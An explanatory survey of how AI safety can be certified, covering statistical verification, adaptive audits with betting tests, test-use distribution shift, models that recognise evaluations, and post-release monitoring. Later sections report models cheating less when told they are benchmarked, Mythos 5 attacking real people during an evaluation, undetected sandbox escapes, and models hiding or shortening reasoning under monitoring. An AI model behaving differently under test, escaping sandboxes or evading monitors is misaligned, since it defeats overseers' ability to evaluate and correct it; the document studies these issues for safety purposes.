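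Certifying that a model never fails is hard partly because of the computation involved. Checking even a simple property of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method works in every case unless P = NP. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide any nontrivial property of their behaviour in every case. Both results concern a single procedure that must work for all systems, whereas a regulator needs to certify only the system in question. In testing terms, a procedure that works for all systems must have 100% power against every alternative, which regulators do not normally demand.

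Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, had already made this point about Rice's theorem. They illustrate it with a program that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. This program defeats the verifier, but the verifier may still work on others. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties. In their example, a filter checks every answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so no rejected answer can reach the user, whatever the model does. The model must always finish its computation, so they propose limiting the number of steps an agent can take.

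Agarwal's second reason is that behaviour does not reveal a system's internal goals. Swapping two neurons together with their connections changes a network's internal activity but not its outputs. Agarwal assumes that alignment depends on internal structure, so two systems with identical outputs on every input can differ in alignment. But the paper also requires alignment to depend only on what a system computes, which contradicts this assumption. Much of the evidence it cites concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, so their outputs are not identical on every input. A later version of the paper relies only on the other two reasons.

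The last reason is that a finite number of tests can't settle a claim about all inputs. This is true for black-box testers, as the run of failing inputs shows. But Agarwal applies it to every fast procedure, on the grounds that one can evaluate the system on only finitely many inputs. A procedure that reads the system's internals can still draw conclusions about inputs it never tries. For example, if a network's last step replaces every output above 1 with 1, inspecting that step proves that no input produces an output of 2.

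*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues and accepts that an algorithm can in principle decide whether a single, fixed, finite system is safe, though this may take impractically long. But no algorithm can do so for all finite systems, or always predict whether a system will remain safe after it modifies itself. A certificate for a self-modifying system may therefore become invalid at the next change, much as a software update can invalidate a driverless car's safety record. The result about self-modification also concerns all systems at once. A filter that the system cannot alter continues to work however much the model behind it changes. Gumbau Mezquita regards such containment as necessary, but also as a sacrifice, because it restricts what the system can become.

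Agarwal's most convincing point is that nobody has a mathematical definition of aligned behaviour. Melo and colleagues agree that the main difficulty with their filter is deciding what it should block. A filter can block every phrase on a list, but no such list defines harmful advice. If a language model checks the answers instead, the guarantee covers only the answers it flags, and any harmful ones it misses get through.

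Agarwal accepts that weaker guarantees are possible, and suggests allowing a small probability of certifying a misaligned system. But in the addition example, a tester who accepts a 5% chance of this error still has to query 95% of the inputs to be sure of certifying a perfect model, so the claim must also change from "no failures" to "a failure rate below some limit". Even then, failures that are rare in the tests may be common in use.

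### Proof instead of tests

A formal proof can cover every input because it starts from the program itself. *PastaLean* (2026) describes a tool that translates Python programs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One example is a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by calculating (n + 1) × n / 2 and rounding down. The statement proved is that twice the program's output equals n(n + 1) for every *n* from zero upwards. The proof relies on n(n + 1) always being even, which means the rounding never changes the result. A language model wrote the statement and the proof, and a person and the Lean checker verified them. But the statement doesn't mention the sum from 1 to *n*, so someone still has to know that n(n + 1) / 2 is the right formula for it.

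A trained network's formula is rarely simple enough to check directly, so verifiers calculate limits on its outputs. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass on *x* unchanged, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range will place it between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of *x* in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. In a large network, the number of splits needed can grow exponentially.

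Agarwal tried this kind of range tracking, without splits, on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The aim was to prove that the output was at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method succeeded for a smaller square with 49% of the area but was inconclusive for one with 64%. Agarwal presents this as an example of the trade-off between the three properties. However, such a small network has at most 529 linear pieces, and a slower verifier could check them all. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so the claim may have been false for part of the region.

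The strongest verifiers, including the winner of the 2026 competition for such tools, combine tighter limits with a careful choice of splits. The competition's organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still describe neural network verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof covers infinitely many images, but only those within that distance.

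Rounding causes another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. A network can therefore violate a property proved for its exact version. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples whose inputs slightly violated the specification. According to Ladner and colleagues, one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could then both count as correct. The 2026 rules require inputs to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers don't treat it as evidence against another tool's proof.

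Converting a model into a verifier's format may also make the verified network differ from the deployed one. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that conversion can lose parts of the program that did not run during the process, or change how the model handles padding. They instead define the network once in Lean and use that definition both to run it and to prove its properties. The proofs do not cover the fast code for graphics processors.

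A developer who needs correct sums every time could have the language model pass the numbers to a small adding program that has been formally proved correct. The proof would cover all inputs, including the trillion that the tester could not try. It would not cover whether the model copies the right numbers from the user's request, but the developer could use the count test to certify that the model rarely gets them wrong.

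## Audits that choose each test after seeing the last result

Auditors looking for a model's weaknesses usually choose prompts based on earlier results rather than drawing a fixed number at random. They might try a few, notice that the model mishandles dates, try more dates, and stop when they are satisfied. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies audits of this kind, which often consist of only 10 to 50 cases because checking the answers is slow and expensive. Such an audit can provide valid evidence that a model has a weakness, but it can certify that the model has none only on the assumption that the auditor would have found any that existed.

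### Why ordinary tests lose their guarantee

Suppose a model must answer at least 90% of prompts correctly, and its true success rate is exactly 90%. An auditor who runs 50 random cases and then applies an exact test at the 5% level will wrongly conclude that the model falls short if it fails ten or more, which happens 2.5% of the time. If the auditor instead repeats the test after every case and stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly failing the model within 50 cases rises to about 13%. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection, but the auditor gets many chances to reject.

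False positives become more likely the more often an auditor checks the results. In a simulated study with 100 looks at the data, Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found false positives 37.6% of the time with an ordinary test and 2.2% with a test designed for repeated looks. With unlimited data, the ordinary test's false positive rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments. In its simulations, even users who stopped only when a sample-size calculator indicated that they had enough data had more than double the intended error rate.

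Following suspicions can also lead to more false accusations. Suppose the 50 cases cover ten topics, with five cases each. For a topic named in advance, a model with a 90% success rate has less than a 1% chance of failing three or more of the five cases. The chance that this happens in at least one of the ten topics is 8%. An auditor who picks the worst topic afterwards and reports it as if they had chosen it in advance therefore makes about ten times as many false accusations.

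The overall failure count also no longer estimates the model's average performance, because the auditor went looking for failures. A tester can correct for this only if they know how likely they were to select each case, which an auditor who follows hunches does not. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, have a computer choose answers for human review at random, with higher probability where a human label is expected to be more informative. A reviewed answer that had a 20% chance of selection then counts five times. The probabilities never fall below a fixed minimum, so every answer has some chance of being reviewed. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the next best method.

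### Testing by betting

The betting tests that work for bounded losses also remain valid when the auditor uses earlier results to decide when to stop and what to test next. The auditor starts with one unit of play money. Before each case, the auditor names a group of prompts, bets that the model's success rate on that group is below the required 90%, and then draws a random prompt from it.

To bet on a success rate of 70%, the auditor multiplies the money by the likelihood ratio of the result. A failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a success by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the model's success rate in the group is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

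0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the success rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

Three failures in a row raise the money to 3, 9 and then 27 units, which is above the threshold of 20 for a test at the 5% level. Three failures and one success leave 21 units, still above the threshold, but a second success reduces the total to 16. Four failures in the first nine cases would also pass the threshold, as would seven in the first 25.

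Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call such a running total an e-process. It is never negative, and under every distribution in the null hypothesis its expected value is at most 1, no matter when the auditor stops. By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, which limits the chance of a false alarm.

To prove this, suppose the auditor stops on reaching 20 units or after *n* cases, whichever comes first. Stopping amounts to staking nothing on every later case, which is also a fair bet, so the expected final amount is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of holding 20 units or more is at most one in 20. This holds for every *n*, so it also covers an auditor who could continue indefinitely. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts that the mathematician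 Jean Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning all of a casino's money.

The proof requires only that each bet is fair or unfavourable given everything that happened before it. The auditor can therefore choose the next group, the next odds and when to stop in any way, as long as each choice comes before the result it concerns. An auditor who notices three failures involving dates can bet on dates from then on, but can't count them as winnings.

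The 5% is an upper limit on the rate of false accusations. In the example, an auditor who checks at most 50 cases falsely accuses a model at 90% about 3% of the time, partly because the money often jumps well past 20. The rate is even further below 5% for better models. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that any money the auditor loses on average also widens this gap.

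Letting the tester choose when to stop usually reduces a test's power. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example in which an ordinary test on 100 observations has 91% power. A sequential likelihood-ratio test has 79% power even if the tester knows the exact alternative, and 47% if the tester has to learn it from the data.

They also show how an auditor who can plan a maximum number of cases can avoid this loss. At each point, the auditor calculates how likely the planned test is to end in rejection if the null is true. Suppose the plan is to run 50 cases and reject after ten failures, and the first 20 cases include six failures. A model at the limit would have a 35% chance of failing at least four of the remaining 30 cases. The auditor may now replace those 30 cases with any new test at a level of 35%, and the overall level is still 2.5%. But an auditor who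 keeps to the original plan can't firmly reject until the tenth failure, whereas the bettor might have stopped after three.

### Two null hypotheses for one audit

Zhou and colleagues use betting to test two hypotheses at once. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use, such as 5%, and on which the model's success rate is below the target.

The null hypothesis is that the model has no failure mode. The auditor tests it with bets like those above and concludes that the model has a weakness if the money reaches 20 units. Zhou and colleagues add two refinements. The auditor can bet on a success rate estimated from earlier results instead of a fixed figure such as 70%. Because early suspicions are often wrong, the auditor can also divide the initial money among many possible starting times, which keeps some in reserve for when the auditor finds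 a real weakness.

The auditor fixes a budget of *m* cases in advance. The null hypothesis is that by case *m*, the auditor's strategy will have settled permanently on groups below the target. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the model passes the audit.

Before case *m*, no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can have power above its significance level. An auditor who will find a weakness at case *m* and one who never will can have identical records up to that point, so any test must treat them alike. From case *m* onwards, the auditor bets that the model will succeed. If the target success rate is 90% and the auditor bets on a rate of 98%, each success multiplies the money by 1.09 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. Turning one unit into 20 then takes 36 successes in a row, while reaching the opposite conclusion takes three failures.

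The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because a strategy can't settle on weak groups if there are none. The auditor can therefore run both tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing.

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's results on 448 difficult science questions, with a target of 85%. Three faulty versions did badly in chemistry, with success rates of 25% to 40% in the worst and 60% to 77% in the mildest. An automated auditor trained small neural networks on the results so far and used them to decide where to test next, asking at most 250 questions. They ran the experiment 100 times for each version.

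No method reported a weakness in the sound model. Betting with both refinements detected the faulty versions most often. Auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance did much worse and often passed faulty models. An auditor who already knew where the weakness lay needed only 15 to 25 questions. The paper's conclusion that 20 observations can be enough to find a fault fits an auditor this well informed. Passing a model took longer because the main experiments set *m* at 40. Better auditors also needed more cases to pass the sound model, because they kept finding its hardest questions.

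The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human reviewers had checked its work on 81 notes in 28 categories. It agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time when identifying high-priority patients. Eleven categories fell below the 83% target. The automated auditor was not told which categories were weak, but it learned to sample them more often, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84. Betting with both refinements again needed fewer cases than every other method except an auditor told in advance which categories to test.

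### What passing the audit certifies

Zhou and colleagues prove that passing can certify the whole model under two conditions. First, the auditor's strategy must be consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the success rate in the groups the auditor selects eventually settles below the target. Second, the budget *m* must grow without limit. The two nulls are then exact opposites, so rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has no weak group.

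Some strategies are consistent, such as random sampling combined with a learning method that eventually discovers where the model fails. But consistency puts no limit on how long that discovery takes, and a real audit has a finite budget. Within that budget, the chance that a faulty model passes is at most 5% plus the chance that the auditor has not settled on the model's weak groups by case *m*. If an auditor would miss the weakness 30% of the time, the guarantee is only that a faulty model passes at most 35% of the time. The 5% comes from the betting method, but the 30% depends on the auditor's skill at finding faults that nobody has yet identified, and it cannot be determined from the audit's results. Any value for it is a contingent modelling assumption about both the auditor and the model.

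When the model is faulty and the auditor is weak, both null hypotheses are false, so this theory does not count a pass as an error. The auditor can even find the weak group and still pass the model. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time in one group and always succeeds elsewhere, and the auditor draws every fifth case from the weak group. The model then succeeds in 96% of the audited cases, so the bet on the model will eventually win. The theory treats that win as correct because the auditor never settled on the weak group. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a model is robust after a weak audit, and repeat a concern that poorly designed attempts to break models may amount to "security theater".

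A finding of weakness is valid whatever the auditor's skill, but only if each case is drawn at random from a group that makes up at least the set share of use. An auditor who writes prompts by hand may not meet this requirement. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a clever auditor might guess three such prompts in a row and reach 27 units, even though the model meets its target in every sizeable group. Zhou and colleagues accept that when the auditor generates the cases, the conclusion applies to the auditor's own distribution, and a failure mode found there may be rarer in use than the 5% threshold.

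The model's null hypothesis is also stricter than it looks. As with hidden subgroups of patients, if the prompt determines whether the model fails, requiring 90% success in every group that makes up 5% of prompts allows failures on at most 0.5% of all prompts. A model that fails on 2% of prompts with no obvious pattern therefore has a failure mode by this definition, though the auditor may never find it.

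### What e-values change about the best test

The money the auditor holds on stopping is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. E-values let the auditor choose the significance level after seeing the data. An auditor with 27 units can report a rejection at level 1/27, or 3.7%, and one with 81 units at 1.2%. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proved that a p-value allows the level to be chosen this way exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value.

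The resulting guarantee limits harm on average. If a false rejection at level α does harm of 1/α, the expected harm is at most 1. Ordinary p-values don't guarantee this, because if the null is true and *p* is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of 1/*p* is infinite. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) show that any rule that cannot be improved on in this setting must use e-values. They recover the Neyman-Pearson lemma when the level is fixed in advance.

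The best e-value is usually defined as the one that maximises the average logarithm of the money, because winnings multiply and this average determines how fast the money grows in the long run. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) proved in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* that exactly one e-value does this for any null hypothesis, however composite, and any single alternative. In the worked example, multiplying by 3 and 0.78 is the best bet if the true success rate is 70%. Koning objects that maximising the average logarithm is not always the right aim. Someone who needs 20 units after one fixed batch of data gains nothing from having more, and should use the classical most powerful test.

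With several alternatives, somebody still has to decide which to bet on, as with a model that may have changed in either direction. The table gives the number of cases the auditor needs to reach 20 units if the money grows at its average logarithmic rate:

| True success rate in the group | Betting on 50% | Betting on 70% | Betting on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 70% | 42 | 19 | 24 |
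| 80% | money shrinks | 160 | 67 |
| 85% | money shrinks | money shrinks | 777 |

*Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) shows that if the alternatives come arbitrarily close to the null, the best worst-case growth rate is zero, which the auditor can achieve by never betting. Maximising the worst-case growth rate therefore doesn't settle which bet to choose in that case. The paper also describes a criterion that compares each bet with the best bet for the same alternative.

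A simpler remedy is to split the money, putting half on 70% and half on 80%. The auditor then reaches 20 units once either half has grown 40-fold. At the average growth rates, this takes at most 24 cases if the true success rate is 70% and at most 83 if it is 80%. Ramdas and Wang conjecture that mixtures of alternatives match the best bet's growth rate in the long run under weak conditions, but they know of no general proof.

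A bet on the wrong alternative can fail completely. In *Betting against the simulator*, Bortolato (2026) audited a simulated service that was supposed to run a small Qwen model. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the service and eight from a trusted copy, and scores each reply by how much it resembles a substitute's. The basic bet multiplies the auditor's money by nine times the share of the total score that went to the service's reply. If the service runs the right model, the nine replies are interchangeable, so that share averages one ninth and the bet is fair. This holds for any scoring rule and any way of choosing prompts, provided the copy answers the same prompt as the service. When the copy answered a random prompt instead, every audit of an honest service ended in a false alarm.

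Choosing prompts according to past winnings reduced the number of queries by up to 61%. A scoring rule pre-trained on one suspected substitute detected substitution after 23 to 50 queries, faster than rules that learned during the audit. But when the service ran the genuine model with less varied answers, the pre-trained rule never detected the change, while the learning rules detected it after 78 to 130 queries. Splitting the betting stake between a pre-trained rule and a learning one took at most 16 more queries than the faster of the two when the model was substituted, and took 95 queries when the genuine model's answers were less varied. Neither kind of rule can detect a difference on prompts the auditor never sends.

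## Deployment that differs from the test, and models that recognise tests

A certificate covers only the population from which the tester drew the cases. If customers use the system in other situations, or if it behaves differently during tests, its failure rate in use can be far above the certified limit, even though the test was valid.

Suppose a manufacturer tests a driverless car on random trips in a region where it snows on one trip in 10,000, then sells it in a region where it snows on one trip in five. The car fails on every snowy trip and on no others. It has a 90.5% chance of completing 1,000 test trips without a failure. If it does, the count test certifies that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of trips. This bound is true in the test region, but the car will fail on 20% of customers' trips.

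Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives snow as one example of such a shift. Another occurs when developers evaluate a language model on a collection with few abusive messages, although some of its users write little else. The shift may affect only some customers. Someone who drives only in a snowy region may drive through snow on nearly every trip, while other owners of the same car never have a problem.

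### Two cars with the same test results

No analysis of the test results can correct for the missing snow. Srivastava proves this with Le Cam's two-point method, which compares two systems that look almost the same in the test but differ widely in the quantity the tester wants to measure. Here, one car never fails and the other fails only in snow. Their failure rates in use are 0% and 20%.

Unless it snows during the test, both cars produce the same results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. The distances of any estimate from 0 and from 20% add up to at least 20 percentage points, so the average error over the two cars is at least 10 points. The chance of no snow in 1,000 trips is 90.5%, so the expected error for at least one of the cars is 9 points or more.

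Srivastava's general bound is half as strong, because the proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two rates:

expected error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Here ε is the failing situation's share of test inputs, δ is its share of use, L is how much higher the failure rate is in that situation, and *m* is the number of tests. For the car, this gives 0.2/4 × 0.905, or about 0.045.

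| Test trips | Chance of at least one snowy trip | Minimum expected error by Srivastava's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.25 percentage points |

Even 30,000 trips may not be enough in practice. They include three snowy trips on average, and a tester who only counts failures will see three in 30,000, which looks like an excellent record. To predict the failure rate in use, the tester has to notice that all three failures happened in snow and find out how often it snows where the customers live.

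The same obstacle limits certification. A test at the 5% level of whether the failure rate in use is below, say, 10% can certify the safe car at most 5.5% of the time after 1,000 trips. The same ceiling applied to the spending agent with a disaster on one task in 10,000, whose losses had no upper limit. A car can do no worse than fail on a trip, but snow is 2,000 times as common in use as in the test, so each snowy trip the tester misses matters 2,000 times as much.

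### What the argument assumes

Srivastava's tester draws cases from the test population and has no information about how the system will be used. A car manufacturer that checked the weather in its sales region would test its car in snow, which would remove the problem.

The proof also assumes that the two systems behave identically except in the situation where the unsafe one fails, so tests in other situations give no sign of the fault. A real car that fails in snow would probably struggle in sleet or on wet leaves too, which might make an observant tester suspicious.

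The tester must also regard the unsafe system as a real possibility. Srivastava constructs worst cases and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models resemble them. An engineer with good reason to think that a car's performance declines gradually as roads get more slippery could learn a lot about how it drives in snow from tests in rain, but would be relying on a modelling assumption.

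Srivastava proves a separate bound for testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier results. For this bound, the failing inputs are scattered at random, so every choice has the same chance ε of finding one. The minimum error is (εL/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the car's numbers. The error is small because randomly scattered failures are, on average, as rare in use as in the tests. The large bound therefore applies to testers who keep drawing from a fixed population, and an auditor who thinks of testing in snow can avoid it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, someone could deliberately build a model that is unsafe throughout its use but that no outside tester with realistic computing power could distinguish from a safe one.

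### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the wording of a task or the accompanying files can reveal that the situation is artificial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British institute AISI, covers its tests of new models before release. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

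A model that recognises tests undermines the sampling assumption behind the count test. Drawing prompts at random from a log makes them representative, but the test also requires each prompt to be as likely to cause a failure in the test as in use. Random sampling can't guarantee this if the model can tell testing from use. In Srivastava's terms, the failing situation might be "nobody is testing", which never occurs among the test inputs. Then ε is zero, (1 − ε)^m is 1 for any number of tests m, and more tests of the same kind don't reduce the error.

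Tests still provide some information if the model fails to recognise some of them. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests, never fails on those, and never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If it fails on 20% of all other prompts, including those in use, it will fail on only 0.8% of tests, which is below a 1% limit. Certifying a failure rate below 1% in use would take about 7,500 tests without a failure instead of 299, because only 4% of the tests provide any evidence. The tester would also have to assume that the 4% figure is accurate and that the unrecognised tests are typical of use.

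AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without acting differently. But a model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

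### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To correct a test result for recognition, a tester would need to know how much and in which direction recognition changes the failure rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. A model that always recognises tests but is perfectly invariant would cause no statistical problem.

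Anthropic scored 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 as showing awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score was supposed to mean that the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

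The available experiments have mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tasks were long, and at some point the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results significantly, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

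The finding that models do worse in tests than in use covers only six models and one kind of task. If it were always true, the count test would still be valid, only harder to pass. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the opposite with a trap that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the research very tentative, but if the result holds, a test identified as one in the prompt could understate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold. The result also suggests that an estimate of the effect for one version may not apply to the next.

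Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that others rely on. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A tester who excluded such failures would risk certifying a model that makes the same mistake in use.

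### What behaviour can show about alignment

Certifying that a model is aligned is harder than certifying a failure rate, because alignment is supposed to hold in every situation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a question of identifiability, that is, whether different explanations of a model's behaviour would ever lead to different data. In this framework, an alignment hypothesis specifies how the model behaves in every possible interaction. The model's behaviour may depend on a signal, such as the style of the prompts, that carries some information about whether the model is being tested.

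The main theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- Some hypotheses let the model's behaviour depend on the signal.
- At least two hypotheses lead to the same behaviour in all the interactions that the tester can observe, but to different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour can distinguish the two hypotheses, however its results are interpreted, because any test record has the same probability under both. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the tester's questions and the model's answers, and each of these is the same under both hypotheses.

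The theorem follows almost directly from the third assumption, which states that the two hypotheses match throughout the test. The theorem doesn't need the signal, since a model that fails only on a few fixed inputs outside the test also satisfies this assumption. The signal matters because it gives a reason to expect such a match in practice and explains why enlarging a test may not help if the new questions are recognisable too.

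Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with agents that have to cross a bridge over lava on a small grid. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has guardrails, but in deployment half the bridges have none. One agent always avoids the lava. Another depends on the guardrails to find its way. A third has the goal of saving steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. All three pass the test. The second agent is fragile, while the third pursues a different goal. That difference matters to an engineer trying to repair them, but the test record does not distinguish between the three agents.

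Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation. The model complied less reliably when the prompt only implied an evaluation. The experiment proves that language models can behave this way, but not that the behaviour arises when nobody intends it.

The theorem doesn't affect claims about a defined domain. Tests can still reveal failures and bound how often they occur under the tested conditions. But tests alone can't show that a system that complies under those conditions is aligned.

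Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between test and use. If V is the total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings, then

V ≤ √(2I),

where I is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test. It measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the model's only clue is a sign that points to the right one 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 10 percentage points. A model that fails on 1% of tests would fail at most 11% of the time in use.

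A tester could therefore obtain a guarantee by making tests indistinguishable from use. To keep the gap below one percentage point, even the best possible guesser would have to be right less than 50.5% of the time. The tester would have to prove that no guesser can do better, which means certifying that the distributions of situations in tests and in use are close. Shi and colleagues showed that this is impossible without assumptions about where the two distributions might differ.

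### Drawing test cases from real use

The most direct remedy for a shift is to take the test cases from real use. If it snows on one trip in five, 14 random trips have a 96% chance of including snow, whereas the manufacturer needed 30,000 trips.

Developers of language models can do something similar with their logs. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using a new model to replay conversations from a recent deployment, after removing details that identify the users. The method is meant to cover more situations than hand-written tests, in more realistic proportions, and to make the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

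A certificate from such a test covers the conversations that people had with the old model. Extending it to conversations with the new model assumes that people will use both in the same way, which is doubtful when the new model can do things that the old one couldn't. Agents are harder to test by replay, because repeating an agent's purchase would spend real money. The tester has to simulate the shop instead, and the agent may recognise from the simulation that it is being tested.

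Outside auditors usually can't see the logs. OpenAI tested whether public data could replace the logs, using about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final answer to every conversation, and an automated judge checked the answers for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. OpenAI then compared the resulting rates with its best estimates from private traffic, because people now use AI differently and older conversations may not provoke the same failures. An auditor without private data couldn't make this comparison.

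According to Srivastava, an imperfect substitute adds at most τL to the error, where τ is its total variation distance from real use. A test on a substitute at a distance of 5% could therefore understate the failure rate by up to five percentage points. That is tolerable if the permitted failure rate is 30%, but not if it is 1%.

### Reweighting for known shifts

If the tester knows how use differs from the test, they can reweight the results, as they can for customers who send different mixes of questions. Each snowy test trip would count 2,000 times and each dry one 0.8 times. The estimate would be correct on average, but it would depend almost entirely on a few snowy trips.

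Sampling the two kinds of weather separately is better. If the car completes 299 random snowy trips and 299 random dry ones without a failure, the tester can certify that the car's failure rate is below 1% in each. The rate is then below 1% for any mixture of the two, so the certificate holds for every customer, however much it snows where they live.

Reweighting works only for shifts that somebody has thought of. It also assumes that snowy trips in the test region are like snowy trips elsewhere, which would be false if the test roads were flat and the customers lived in the mountains. If every test is recognisable, reweighting can't correct for recognition at all, because the data include no observations of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

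### Monitoring after release

Monitoring avoids the gap between test and use by collecting evidence during use. The first few customers in the snowy region would soon discover that the car is faulty. But those customers bear the risk, so monitoring suits failures that are reversible or that the developer can block in time.

The developer also has to detect the failures. If a monitor catches at least half of them and raises no false alarms, 598 random uses without an alarm are enough to certify a failure rate below 1%, compared with 299 for a perfect monitor. But the catch rate is usually measured in tests, and it may be lower in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

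One of AISI's experiments measured how often models could evade a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. The task was to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2, tested without its safeguards, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

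Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI tested earlier, the figure was at most six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

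AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

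A monitor can also change the behaviour it measures. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. A certificate based on evidence from monitored use therefore applies only while the developer keeps the monitor running.

### Evidence from inside the model

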